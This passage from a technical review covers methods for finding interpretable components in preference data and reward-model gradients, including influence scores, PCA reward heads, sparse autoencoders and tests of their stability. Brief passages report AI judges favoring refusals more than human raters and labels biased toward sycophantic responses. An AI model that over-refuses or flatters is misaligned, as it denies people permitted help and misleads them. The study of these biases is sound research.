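Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, came closest to the missing study. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, again with LoRA, on 15,000 preference pairs from an Anthropic helpfulness dataset. Each pair's gradient had 42 million entries, which they reduced to about 65,000 numbers by shuffling them, applying a random projection and adding up the results in bins. This cut the storage needed for all the gradients from 2.4 terabytes to less than 4 gigabytes.

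They used these gradients to find biased labels. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56 percent of the labels so that the longer response was marked as preferred. They built a validation set of 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and short. Their influence score estimates whether learning from a training pair would raise or lower the loss on this set, and pairs that would raise it are likely to reward length for its own sake. The score was better at detecting the flipped labels than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection, and it was also better at detecting labels flipped in favor of sycophantic responses. Human annotators checked 100 pairs that the method had flagged in the original data and judged 47 to be mislabeled.

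An influence score is a curvature-corrected inner product between a preference pair's gradient and the validation gradient. The validation gradient therefore acts like a single component that the researchers chose in advance, and the score measures how much of it each pair contains. Running dictionary learning on the same stored gradients would show whether a length component appears without being specified in advance, and the results could be checked against the labels known to be flipped.

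Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split preferences by person. They froze an existing eight-billion-parameter reward model and fitted new heads to its representation differences. Each annotator's head was the sum of a shared direction and a personal deviation. For 200 annotators from one dataset, the new heads predicted unseen choices about 3 percentage points more accurately than the original head. Removing the personal deviations changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. This isn't simply because the method can't detect personal directions, since it recovered them in artificial data where annotators disagreed by design.

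Like the linear head in the first section, these heads are essentially weighted sums of pair gradients. Eldagla and colleagues divided the sum by annotator, so dividing it by content would require a further step. Their method also can't show how the pairs would change the layers below the head, because those layers stay fixed. A decomposition of full pair gradients could show both the division by content and the effect on the lower layers.

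### What would change with preference pairs

The subtraction in a pair gradient should remove most of what Rosser found. Two answers to an arithmetic question both do arithmetic, so little of the arithmetic atom would remain. What is left would reflect how the better answer differs from the worse one, which is what we want to learn from preference data.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this cancellation in DPO policies, using five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In a representative pair gradient, 91 to 95 percent of the entries were near zero, compared with 4 to 20 percent in a gradient for the chosen response alone. They attribute the difference to words the two responses share, especially at the beginning.

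The real contrast between pair gradients and single-response gradients may be smaller. Sasaki and Sato don't state the threshold below which they counted an entry as near zero, and their pair gradients include the DPO constant β, while their single-response gradients do not. A typical β of 0.1 makes every entry ten times smaller, which would put more entries below any fixed threshold even if nothing canceled. Different pairs can also have their large entries in different places, so the pairs together could need many components even if each gradient has few large entries.

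A second measurement by Sasaki and Sato doesn't depend on scale. For GPT-2 Small, they averaged the gradients of 100 pairs about helpfulness and 100 pairs about harmlessness, then compared the largest 1 percent of entries in each average. About 32 percent of these entries overlapped for pair gradients, compared with 71 percent for gradients of the chosen responses. Sasaki and Sato interpret the low overlap as a sign that the two kinds of preference affect different parameters, which would help a decomposition separate them. However, subtracting two similar gradients leaves a small signal, so noise in the averages could also reduce the overlap. Comparing two halves of the helpfulness data would show how much noise reduces it.

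Cancellation should also be weaker in a reward model. DPO uses the log-probability of a response, which is a sum over its tokens. If two responses start with the same sentence, that sentence contributes identical terms to both sums, and these terms cancel exactly. A reward model usually computes its score from the representation at the final token, which depends on everything before it. A shared opening can therefore affect the two scores differently, so its contributions cancel only in part.

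Rosser's pipeline would need some changes to handle what remains, including to its scaling to unit length. Suppose the gradients of the chosen and rejected scores both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.98. Their difference has length 0.2, so scaling it to length 1 magnifies it fivefold. If the two responses differ only in a trivial choice of words, that choice would count as much as a serious factual error in another pair.

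The coherence score could also reject a good component, such as a length atom shared by pairs that favor longer responses and pairs that favor shorter ones. If the top 20 pairs contained ten of each kind, and the two kinds had exactly opposite gradients, the coherence would be −0.05. Reversing the gradients that have negative coefficients before the comparison would raise it to 1.

### Which checkpoint to use

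Without scaling, the error weight has a large effect on the result. Suppose that 80 pairs teach accuracy and 20 teach length, and that all their gradients are equally long before weighting. At the start of training, every error weight is 0.5, so the accuracy pairs provide 80 percent of the total push. Later, the model ranks the accuracy pairs correctly by a margin of 3 but still scores the two responses in each length pair equally. The accuracy pairs' weights have fallen to about 0.05 while the length pairs' weights are still 0.5, so the length pairs now provide 72 percent of the push. A decomposition would therefore give very different results at these two points, even though the data are the same.

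*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) reports a shift of this kind during DPO-style training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on long reasoning problems. It scores each preference pair by how useful its gradient is to the model at that moment. The score is highest when the model is confidently wrong and vanishes when it is already right. The ranking of the pairs changed substantially during training. Because the score depends on the model's current confidence, this result shows that different pairs become influential over time, but not whether their gradients also change direction.

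For DPO, the start of training is a largely neutral point at which to take gradients, because the policy and the reference model are identical and every pair has an error weight of 0.5. It works less well for a reward model, whose head is new. The gradient reaches the backbone through the head, so if the head starts at zero, the backbone receives no gradient. If the head starts with small random values, the backbone gradients depend on an arbitrary mixture of features. A researcher interested in the backbone would have to wait until the head has learned something, but by then the error weights differ from pair to pair.

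To avoid this problem, a researcher can compute the gradient of the score difference D, which doesn't contain the error weight, and record each pair's weight separately at every training step. The sum of a pair's weights over the run measures how much the pair contributed, as long as the gradients of D change little. Multiplying that sum by the pair's coefficient on an atom, then adding the products over all pairs, would estimate how far training moved the model along that atom.

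Sasaki and Sato recorded such running totals for DPO policies trained on 1,000 pairs. If all pairs contributed equally, the top tenth would hold 10 percent of the total. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top tenth held 12 percent after one pass through the data, 42 percent after two and 52 percent after three. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 11, 40 and 44 percent. Developers usually train reward models for a single pass, so their totals might also stay fairly even. A snapshot at the end of training can be far more uneven than the totals because it leaves out what the model learned earlier.

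The running totals don't solve the problem of changing gradients. Xie and colleagues recorded drift in representation distances, which suggests that one checkpoint may not be enough for a reward model. Rosser used only one, taken after fine-tuning. Fitting the same dictionary to gradients from several checkpoints would show whether the atoms persist.

### Clustering chosen responses in GAW-PO

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, grouped gradients from a preference dataset in order to train a better policy. DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected response, including correct steps and appropriate formatting. GAW-PO reduces this penalty for tokens whose gradients resemble those of good responses. For each rejected token, it takes the inner product of the token's gradient with two others, the gradient of the paired chosen response and the average gradient of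 all chosen responses. It calls the larger value s and gives the token the weight

1 / (1 + e^(s/m)),

where m is the largest absolute value of s in that response. The ratio s/m lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between about 0.27 and 0.73.

A single average may blur different kinds of good response, so Dutulescu and colleagues also tried replacing it with cluster centers. They compressed each chosen response's gradient to 1,000 numbers, clustered the compressed gradients by direction with a form of k-means, and recalculated the centers from the uncompressed gradients. A rejected token received a lower weight if it resembled its paired chosen response or any of the centers.

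The clusters contain gradients of chosen responses alone, so gradients of rejected responses haven't canceled any part of them. The clusters may well reflect types of task, as Rosser's atoms do, but Dutulescu and colleagues don't describe what is in them.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 209,000 pairs with each version and measured the average score on 11 benchmarks over three runs. Every version in the table used a β of 0.002, which lets the policy move unusually far from the reference model.

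| Weights based on the paired response and | Average score | HumanEval+ (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global mean | 47.82 | 75.35 | 35.04 |
| Two cluster centers | 46.60 | 63.01 | 34.90 |
| Four cluster centers | 47.94 | 75.63 | 35.94 |
| Eight cluster centers | 47.89 | 75.61 | 36.38 |
| Neither: the same weight for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 | 34.75 |
| Neither: random weights | 44.46 | 53.88 | 34.82 |

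Four clusters beat the global mean by 0.12 points. This lead is smaller than its standard error, which the standard deviations that Dutulescu and colleagues report for each benchmark imply is about 0.18 if the benchmarks vary independently. More than two thirds of the lead comes from GPQA, where the four-cluster runs' scores had a standard deviation of 2.32. Four was also the best of the three cluster counts they tried, so the small lead is even weaker evidence.

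The loss with two clusters is much larger, at 1.22 points, and nearly all of it comes from HumanEval+, where the score fell to about the level of the version with equal weights. It is unclear why two clusters would harm coding when a global mean, four clusters and eight clusters do not. HumanEval+ also accounts for more than half of the 2.09-point advantage that GAW-PO with a global mean has over equal weights. Gradient directions seem to help choose which tokens to penalize, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on one benchmark.

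Dutulescu and colleagues also counted how often the dataset-wide directions, rather than the paired response, determined a token's score. The share rose from 21 percent with a single global mean to 47 percent with eight clusters. They take the increase as evidence that the clusters capture something the paired responses miss, but the share could not have fallen, however the gradients were grouped. The global mean is a weighted average of the cluster centers, so for any token, at least one center must have an inner product at least as large as the mean's.

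## Can the components be found without computing gradients?

Pair gradients take a lot of computation and storage. A researcher can reduce both by subtracting the rejected response's representation from the chosen one's and decomposing these differences instead. Each difference has only a few thousand entries, and computing it takes one run of a model on each response. This approach has produced many components that a person can name. How much a researcher can learn from them about a particular reward model depends on where the representations come from.

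### When a difference can replace a gradient

For a linear head on fixed representations, each pair's gradient is the representation difference times the error weight, with the sign reversed. Decomposing the differences is therefore the same as decomposing the gradients without their error weights.

If training also updates the backbone, the representation differences capture only the head's part of the gradient. Two pairs with the same difference can produce backbone gradients that point in different directions. The correlations that Xie and colleagues found between representation distance and gradient size don't rule this out, because they concern only the lengths of the vectors.

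Researchers can also take the representations from a separate text-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The differences between the chosen and rejected responses' embeddings are then exact gradients, up to the error weight, for a different reward model with a linear head on frozen embeddings. The accuracy of that simple model roughly indicates how much the substitution leaves out.

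In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model and fine-tuned an ordinary three-billion-parameter reward model. They measured how well each predicted the raters' choices by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of the pairs. The linear model averaged 0.70 over five datasets, and the fine-tuned model averaged 0.77. The embedding differences therefore contain most of what a reward model can learn about these labels, but the share varies a great deal between datasets.

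### One reward head per component

Luo and colleagues take their representations from existing reward models. Their method, Decomposed Reward Models, begins with 550,000 preference pairs from a public mixture, some labeled by people and others by GPT models. For each pair, they subtract the rejected response's representation from the chosen one's. The resulting vector has 2,048 entries for Gemma-2B-RM, a reward model with two billion parameters, and 4,096 for the larger Llama3-8B-RM.

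PCA then finds the components of these differences. Each component v becomes the head of a new reward model, which scores a response as v · h and needs no further training. In most experiments, Luo and colleagues use the first 50 components with both signs, which makes 100 heads.

They tested individual heads on RewardBench and on five categories of Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a benchmark of context-dependent preferences. For comparison, they trained a single head on the same 550,000 pairs with the same fixed backbone. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of the best component in brackets. Component 0 has the widest spread.

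| Category | Gemma, trained head | Gemma, best component | Llama, trained head | Llama, best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3 | 73.5 (0) | 86.2 | 86.9 (0) |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 46.7 | 66.0 (3) | 68.4 | 69.5 (3) |
| RewardBench, Safety | 75.9 | 74.5 (0, 8) | 86.8 | 88.6 (0) |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 75.9 | 82.1 (32) | 91.2 | 92.3 (0) |
| RPR, user-friendliness | 50.6 | 79.8 (9, 26) | 71.9 | 89.9 (10) |
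| RPR, storytelling | 66.2 | 82.5 (12) | 83.8 | 91.2 (5) |
| RPR, linguistic creativity | 81.7 | 88.5 (12) | 87.5 | 98.1 (37) |
| RPR, scientific rigor | 88.1 | 88.1 (34) | 94.0 | 96.4 (0) |
| RPR, humor | 69.0 | 96.4 (9) | 89.3 | 95.2 (7, 37) |

On RewardBench as a whole, component 0 does about as well as the trained head, even though PCA hardly uses the labels. Luo and colleagues take this as support for their link between PCA and preference learning. A simpler explanation is that both backbones come from reward models that were already trained. That training separates good and bad responses along the direction of the score, and PCA may be recovering that direction.

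The matches with named attributes are less clear than they appear in the table. Luo and colleagues chose the best head for each category using the test examples themselves, and some of the RPR categories have fewer than a hundred test examples. With Gemma, component 9 was the best for humor and tied for the best on user-friendliness, and component 12 was the best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. The researchers also didn't read examples to find out what the heads represent.

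High accuracy in a category is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any direction even slightly aligned with humor may rank most humor pairs correctly if the chosen response is always the funnier one. The study doesn't compare these scores with those of the best of 100 random directions, which would be a fair baseline.

### Weighting the heads with five examples

To adapt to a new user, the method needs a few pairs that show what the user prefers. It computes the Bradley-Terry loss L(j) of every head j on these pairs and gives the head the weight

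k(j) = e^(−L(j)) / (sum of e^(−L) over all heads).

The final score is the weighted sum of the heads' scores. Luo and colleagues treated each benchmark category as a user and took the example pairs from the test data, 15 per category for RewardBench and 5 for RPR. They also tried the procedure with 100 random heads, drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution. The table gives overall accuracy in percent. The last base model, gemma-2-9b-it, is a chat model that hasn't been trained to score responses.

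| Base model | Benchmark | Single trained head | Random heads, uniform | Random heads, normal | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| Gemma-2B-RM | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 77.1 | 90.0 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RewardBench | 87.1 | 85.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RPR | 84.4 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | not reported | 83.0 |
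| gemma-2-9b-it | RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | not reported | 79.6 |

The principal components have the highest overall score in every row. But the single head does not use the example pairs, so random heads are a better baseline. With Gemma-2B-RM, uniform random heads account for about two thirds of the improvement over the single head on RewardBench and nearly three quarters on RPR. For gemma-2-9b-it, Luo and colleagues report gains of 7.8 and 26 percent over the single head, but those figures match the gains over random heads. The gains over the single head are 7.1 and 5.0 percentage points.

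The weighting formula helps explain why random heads can do so well. Write x for the average of v · d over the example pairs, where d is the difference vector. The losses of v and −v differ by exactly x, so the weight on v is e^x times the weight on −v. The two heads partly cancel, and what remains of v is positive if the examples favor it on average and negative if they don't. When the margins are small, the remainder is roughly proportional to x. Leaving aside a rescaling of the features, the combined head is then close to

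constant × (x(1) × v(1) + x(2) × v(2) + … + x(50) × v(50)),

which is the average difference vector of the example pairs, projected onto the 50 components. For a linear head that starts at zero, the first training step on those pairs would follow the same average. The procedure therefore resembles a single step of ordinary reward model training, restricted to 50 directions. Random heads give a noisier version of the same step.

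Rotating the 50 components among themselves would leave this projection unchanged. The good results suggest that the components together span a useful space, but they don't show that any one of them corresponds to a human preference.

### What a dataset can measure and what raters express

In Decomposed Reward Models, the 550,000 pairs supply directions in which responses differ, and the handful of example labels determine which way is preferred along each one. Movva and colleagues explicitly make a similar distinction. They call the features that vary between the two responses in a dataset's pairs its measurable preferences, and the features that predict which response the raters chose its expressed preferences.

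The first kind doesn't depend on the labels. If both responses to every prompt reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, neither the raters' choices nor the pair gradients will show which values the raters prefer.

Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show how much the choice of responses matters. Raters for both received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values with a chatbot. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models, sampled at high temperature (a setting that makes the output more random), and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses come from a single model, which was instructed to write four responses with diverse values. They vary more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or recommend practical steps. A developer could use this kind of comparison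 to check a set of responses before paying anyone to label them.

### From embedding differences to named features

Movva and colleagues find measurable preferences with a sparse autoencoder. They randomly order the two responses in each pair so that the order is unrelated to the label. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the difference between the two embeddings from 32 features, of which an average of four are active per pair.

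Most sparse autoencoders allow only non-negative activations. Movva and colleagues found that such autoencoders learned the same concept twice on these data, once for its presence in A and once for its presence in B, so they let activations take either sign. A positive value means A shows the feature more strongly, and a negative value means B does. The objection to a shared atom for "longer" and "shorter" is weaker here, because a separate step uses the labels to recover the direction of the preference.

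To name a feature, they show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature has a large value and ask what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits the name better. The correlation between these judgments and the feature's values measures the quality of the name. They generate five candidate names, keep the best one, and drop the feature if that name's correlation isn't statistically significant.

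Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature z affects the choice:

probability that A wins = s(α + β × z + γ × length difference).

The length term prevents a feature from getting credit just for making responses longer. The results are changes in win rate. For example, on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbot answers, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text raises a response's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points.

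Averaged over seven datasets, 19.6 of the 32 features received a significant name, compared with 4.9 of the first 32 principal components. Sparsity has a large advantage here, but the threshold for significance is low. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and the average was 0.33. A name like "uses informal language" may therefore describe only part of what activates the feature. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the names as starting points and reading examples at different feature values.

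The number of features is also partly a choice, as Dorrell's result on splitting categories suggests. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features gave 24 distinct ones with significant names, and one with 128 features gave 72. The larger lists didn't improve the prediction of preferences, so Movva and colleagues kept the shorter one.

For part of Community Alignment, raters wrote down why they chose a response. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the four active features of each pair and found at least one match 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for four inactive features. The method never used the explanations, so the difference is good evidence that many features correspond to reasons people give, although the high rate for inactive features shows that some matches are easy to get.

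Other methods skip the embeddings and ask a language model to propose the features. Inverse Constitutional AI does this for individual pairs and then clusters the proposals. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from this method and their own on each of five datasets. 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted preferences, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which tended to find broad principles and missed the LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart) also uses a language model to identify the distinguishing concepts, then relates them to preferences with a regression across several domains.

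### How much of the signal the features explain

The sparse features capture most of the predictable signal on some datasets and less than a third of it on another. Movva and colleagues report AUC separately for five of their seven datasets. The last column shows the sparse features' advantage over guessing as a share of the fine-tuned reward model's advantage.

| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embedding difference | Fine-tuned reward model | Share explained (%) |
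|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30 |

The average share is 67 percent. The sparse features keep 84 percent of the full embedding difference's advantage, so reducing 1,536 numbers to about four active features loses fairly little.

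HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, is the exception. About 70 percent of the gap between the features and the reward model arises before the autoencoder is applied, because a linear model on the full embeddings also does poorly. Some of the missing information is in the prompt, which the standard method ignores. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine the prompt's embedding with the response's, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. Averaged over all the datasets, the gain was less than 0.01.

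They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. For example, two programs that differ by one character would have nearly identical embeddings, so decomposing the difference could not show why one is better. With these prompts removed, the shares in the table apply only to fairly subjective conversations.

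### The conflict over refusals

On LMArena, refusing the user's request has the largest effect of any feature, lowering a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. On HH-RLHF, responses that engage with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing have a win rate 14 points lower. Developers often combine preference datasets, and a reward model trained on both would receive conflicting training signals about refusal.

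The two features come from separate autoencoders, so they aren't exactly the same concept. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly appropriate, while the other response often contained sexual or otherwise harmful content. Users overwhelmingly chose that other response. Some refusals are unnecessary, though, and users may reasonably dislike those.

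To test whether these pairs affect training, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of those with the largest values of the refusal feature and trained a reward model on the edited data. Reversing 1,000 labels raised accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25 percent, from 8.9 to 46.2 percent. Accuracy in the other sections, including math and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

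This is the strongest evidence that a component found without gradients can matter for training. The description of the data led to a prediction about a reward model, and changing the data changed the model in the expected direction. The sparse autoencoder may not have been necessary, since an ordinary search for refusals might have found many of the same pairs, though a developer would have had to suspect refusals first. The edited model still gets more than half of the safety examples wrong, so reversing these labels removes only part of the problem.

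Disagreements between raters within one dataset seem to have a smaller effect. On Community Alignment, the most divisive feature was whether a response used paragraphs or a list. Most raters preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's preference on this one feature from 16 conversations improved AUC by up to 1.1 percent, a modest gain but larger than Eldagla and colleagues found when they gave each annotator a personal direction covering everything at once.

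### Language models as judges

The labels can also come from language models. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (ICLR workshop, 2026), Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith had three models judge the same 27,734 pairs of responses from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment. Because the responses were the same, the data could measure the same preferences in each judge, and only the preferences the judges expressed could differ.

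They compared five ways of extracting 32 features. Three use embedding differences: PCA, a sparse autoencoder with 32 features, and a larger autoencoder from which a regression picks the 32 features that best predict the judge's choices. The other two first train a small neural network to predict the judge's choices, then run PCA or a sparse autoencoder on its last internal layer. The table shows how many features received a reliable description and how well all 32 predicted each judge's choices.

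| Method | Reliable descriptions (of 32) | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUC, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, 32 features selected | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PCA on trained network | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sparse autoencoder on trained network | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

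The trained network is effectively a small reward model with a linear head on its last layer. Representations from a model trained on the preferences predict the choices much better, but people can name far fewer of their components. This may be because the network only has to produce a single score, so training doesn't push it to represent humor, tone and caution separately.

Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the relation between embedding differences and the judges' choices is strongly nonlinear. Their comparison can't establish this, because the network receives the prompt and the other methods don't. They also describe two 80/20 splits of the data, one for training the network and one for the final regression. If the splits differ, the network was trained on some of the regression's test pairs, which would inflate its AUC.

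The judges agreed with human raters on about 70 percent of the pairs and with one another on about 82 percent. The judges favored refusals more than people did, and Claude was the most cautious overall. They also favored responses about concrete structures and measurable processes, whereas people slightly preferred flexibility and openness to uncertainty.

A second experiment used comments from two Reddit forums, on legal advice and academia. GPT-5.1 disfavored legal comments that pointed to external resources, while Reddit users rated them highly. GPT-5.1 agreed with the users on only about 30 percent of the pairs, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Its preferences may really be the opposite of the users', but a reversed label somewhere in the processing would produce the same figure, so these results need checking.

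### One dataset, different models

A list of features and win rates describes a dataset, so it is the same for every model trained on that dataset. But what a model learns also depends on its starting point. The earlier toy pair, with a difference of (0.1, 0.6) in accuracy and length, had an error weight of about 0.475 for a head of (1, 0). A model whose head starts at (1, 5) already scores the longer response 3.1 higher, so the error weight is about 0.04 and the same pair changes the head only about an eleventh as much.

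The model may also learn a broader or narrower rule than the one the raters followed. On Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the raters describe themselves as politically center or left. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons.

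A reward model could learn from such pairs to penalize irrelevant advice, or to penalize sustainability even when the user asks about it. Both rules fit the labels, and the embedding differences are the same under both. The pair gradients of a particular model could show which rule it is learning, because they depend on how that model represents the prompt and response together. No one has yet directly compared the two approaches on the same data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has tried to predict what a policy will learn from DPO before training it.

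## How is a decomposition validated?

Sparse dictionary learning returns as many components as researchers request, even from random noise. Researchers therefore need to test the components, and each test needs a control that shows the score that meaningless components would get. The table lists seven tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Control | What may still be wrong after a pass |
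|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error on new pairs | Random atoms with fitted coefficients | The atoms may be arbitrary |
| Prediction of held-out labels | Equally many random directions | The components may work only as a group |
| Agreement across random seeds and data halves | Different starting values, and halves with no prompts in common | A reproducible component may mix several features |
| Blind naming by people or models | Random directions hidden among the components | The name may fit the text but not what the model learned |
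| Recovery of planted components | The same data with nothing planted | Natural components may be rarer or weaker |
| Steering | Random directions of the same length | The direction may have existed before training |
| Retraining with the responsible pairs removed or relabeled | Removing or relabeling equally many random pairs | The pairs may share more than the component |

The first five tests concern the decomposition. Steering concerns the model, and only retraining shows what the data did to it.

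### Reconstruction and prediction

A decomposition can have low reconstruction error, meaning that sums of its atoms come close to the original vectors, and still miss most of the directions that the vectors were made from. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial vectors, each made from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each vector, found 43 percent. All four found mainly the most common directions.

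Preference data probably has the same problem. Length and formatting differ in most pairs, so a dictionary could reconstruct the gradients well and still have no atom for a rare feature such as compliance with dangerous requests.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for fully trained ones. However, the loosest of the three random baselines still lets atoms learn a great deal. Each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, but it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions in the main model they used, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

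Testing whether the components predict held-out labels connects them to the raters' choices. With pair gradients, the test is invalid if the gradient's sign reveals which response won. To prevent this, a researcher can put the two responses in random order, as Movva and colleagues did, take the gradient of the first score minus the second, and predict the winner. Even then, accurate prediction supports the components only as a group, as with Luo and colleagues' reward heads, and random directions are a strong baseline.

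### The stability problem

If a dictionary is arbitrary, refitting it from a different random start should give different atoms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (ICLR 2026) ran this test on language model activations. They trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed for the initial weights.

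Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which reconstructs it. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42 percent of their roughly 33,000 features. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, shared 30 percent. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. TopK autoencoders were less stable than older ones that use a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose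 conclude that a sparse autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model truly uses.

Real agreement may be even lower, because a cosine threshold of 0.7 lets two features match when they are about 45 degrees apart. The mixed PCA component in the earlier toy example is 44 degrees from the accuracy axis, so it would count as the accuracy feature.

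In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that don't reappear across runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 activations and counted how often each feature of one run had a match in the others. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model was different, the dictionary was smaller, and the matching rule checked only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

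The unstable features were active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and removing them had much less effect on the model's predictions. But together they covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run. For example, one run might divide refusals into polite and blunt ones, and another into short and long ones. A researcher could then say that the data contains several kinds of refusal, but not that any one feature is a natural unit.

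### What this implies for gradient dictionaries

No one appears to have measured seed stability for a dictionary of pair gradients, but there are reasons to expect it to be worse than for activations, mainly the smaller amount of data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different numbers of tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but in one type of autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of the features strictly matched those of the reference, compared with 29 percent at 50 million tokens.

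For a dictionary of 16,000 features, one of the main sizes in that study, 5 million tokens is about 300 per feature. Rosser's 500 atoms came from 5,000 documents, or 10 per atom. The 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, would be enough for only about 1,260 atoms at 300 pairs per atom. The comparison is rough, since a gradient summarizes a whole response and an activation covers one token. But it suggests that gradient dictionaries should be small, and that a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that there was enough data.

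More data doesn't guarantee agreement either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an autoencoder trained on a full dataset and one trained on a random part of it converge to the same features as the data grows, but only if the training objective has a single best set of features and training finds it. Gerasimov and colleagues' results make the first condition doubtful. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the objective's many local optima, which violates the second condition.

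Given the curvature estimate, a researcher could repeat Rosser's analysis with nine seeds in less than four hours. If coefficients can be negative, the matching should use the absolute value of the cosine. The starting values must also differ between seeds. Paulo and Belrose report that one public collection of autoencoders used the same seed throughout, which probably explains why another team found that the autoencoders' features matched so well across layers.

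If dictionaries fitted with different seeds on the full dataset agree, but dictionaries fitted on two halves of it disagree, the dataset is probably too small. PCA needs the split-half test because it gives the same result for every seed. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a component is a single feature, as the 44-degree mixture illustrates.

As a partial remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. For preference data, this method might lose rare components, since unstable features tend to be rare.

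The list of pairs assigned to an atom can be unstable too. Li (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that setting one feature to zero changed which features a TopK autoencoder selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases, because many unselected features lie just below the cutoff. Before removing an atom's pairs, a researcher should therefore check how much the list changes between runs.

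### Names that fit too easily

Movva and colleagues ran a blind naming test, which checks whether a component's name fits new examples. Rosser didn't run one, so the atoms' descriptions may not fit new documents.

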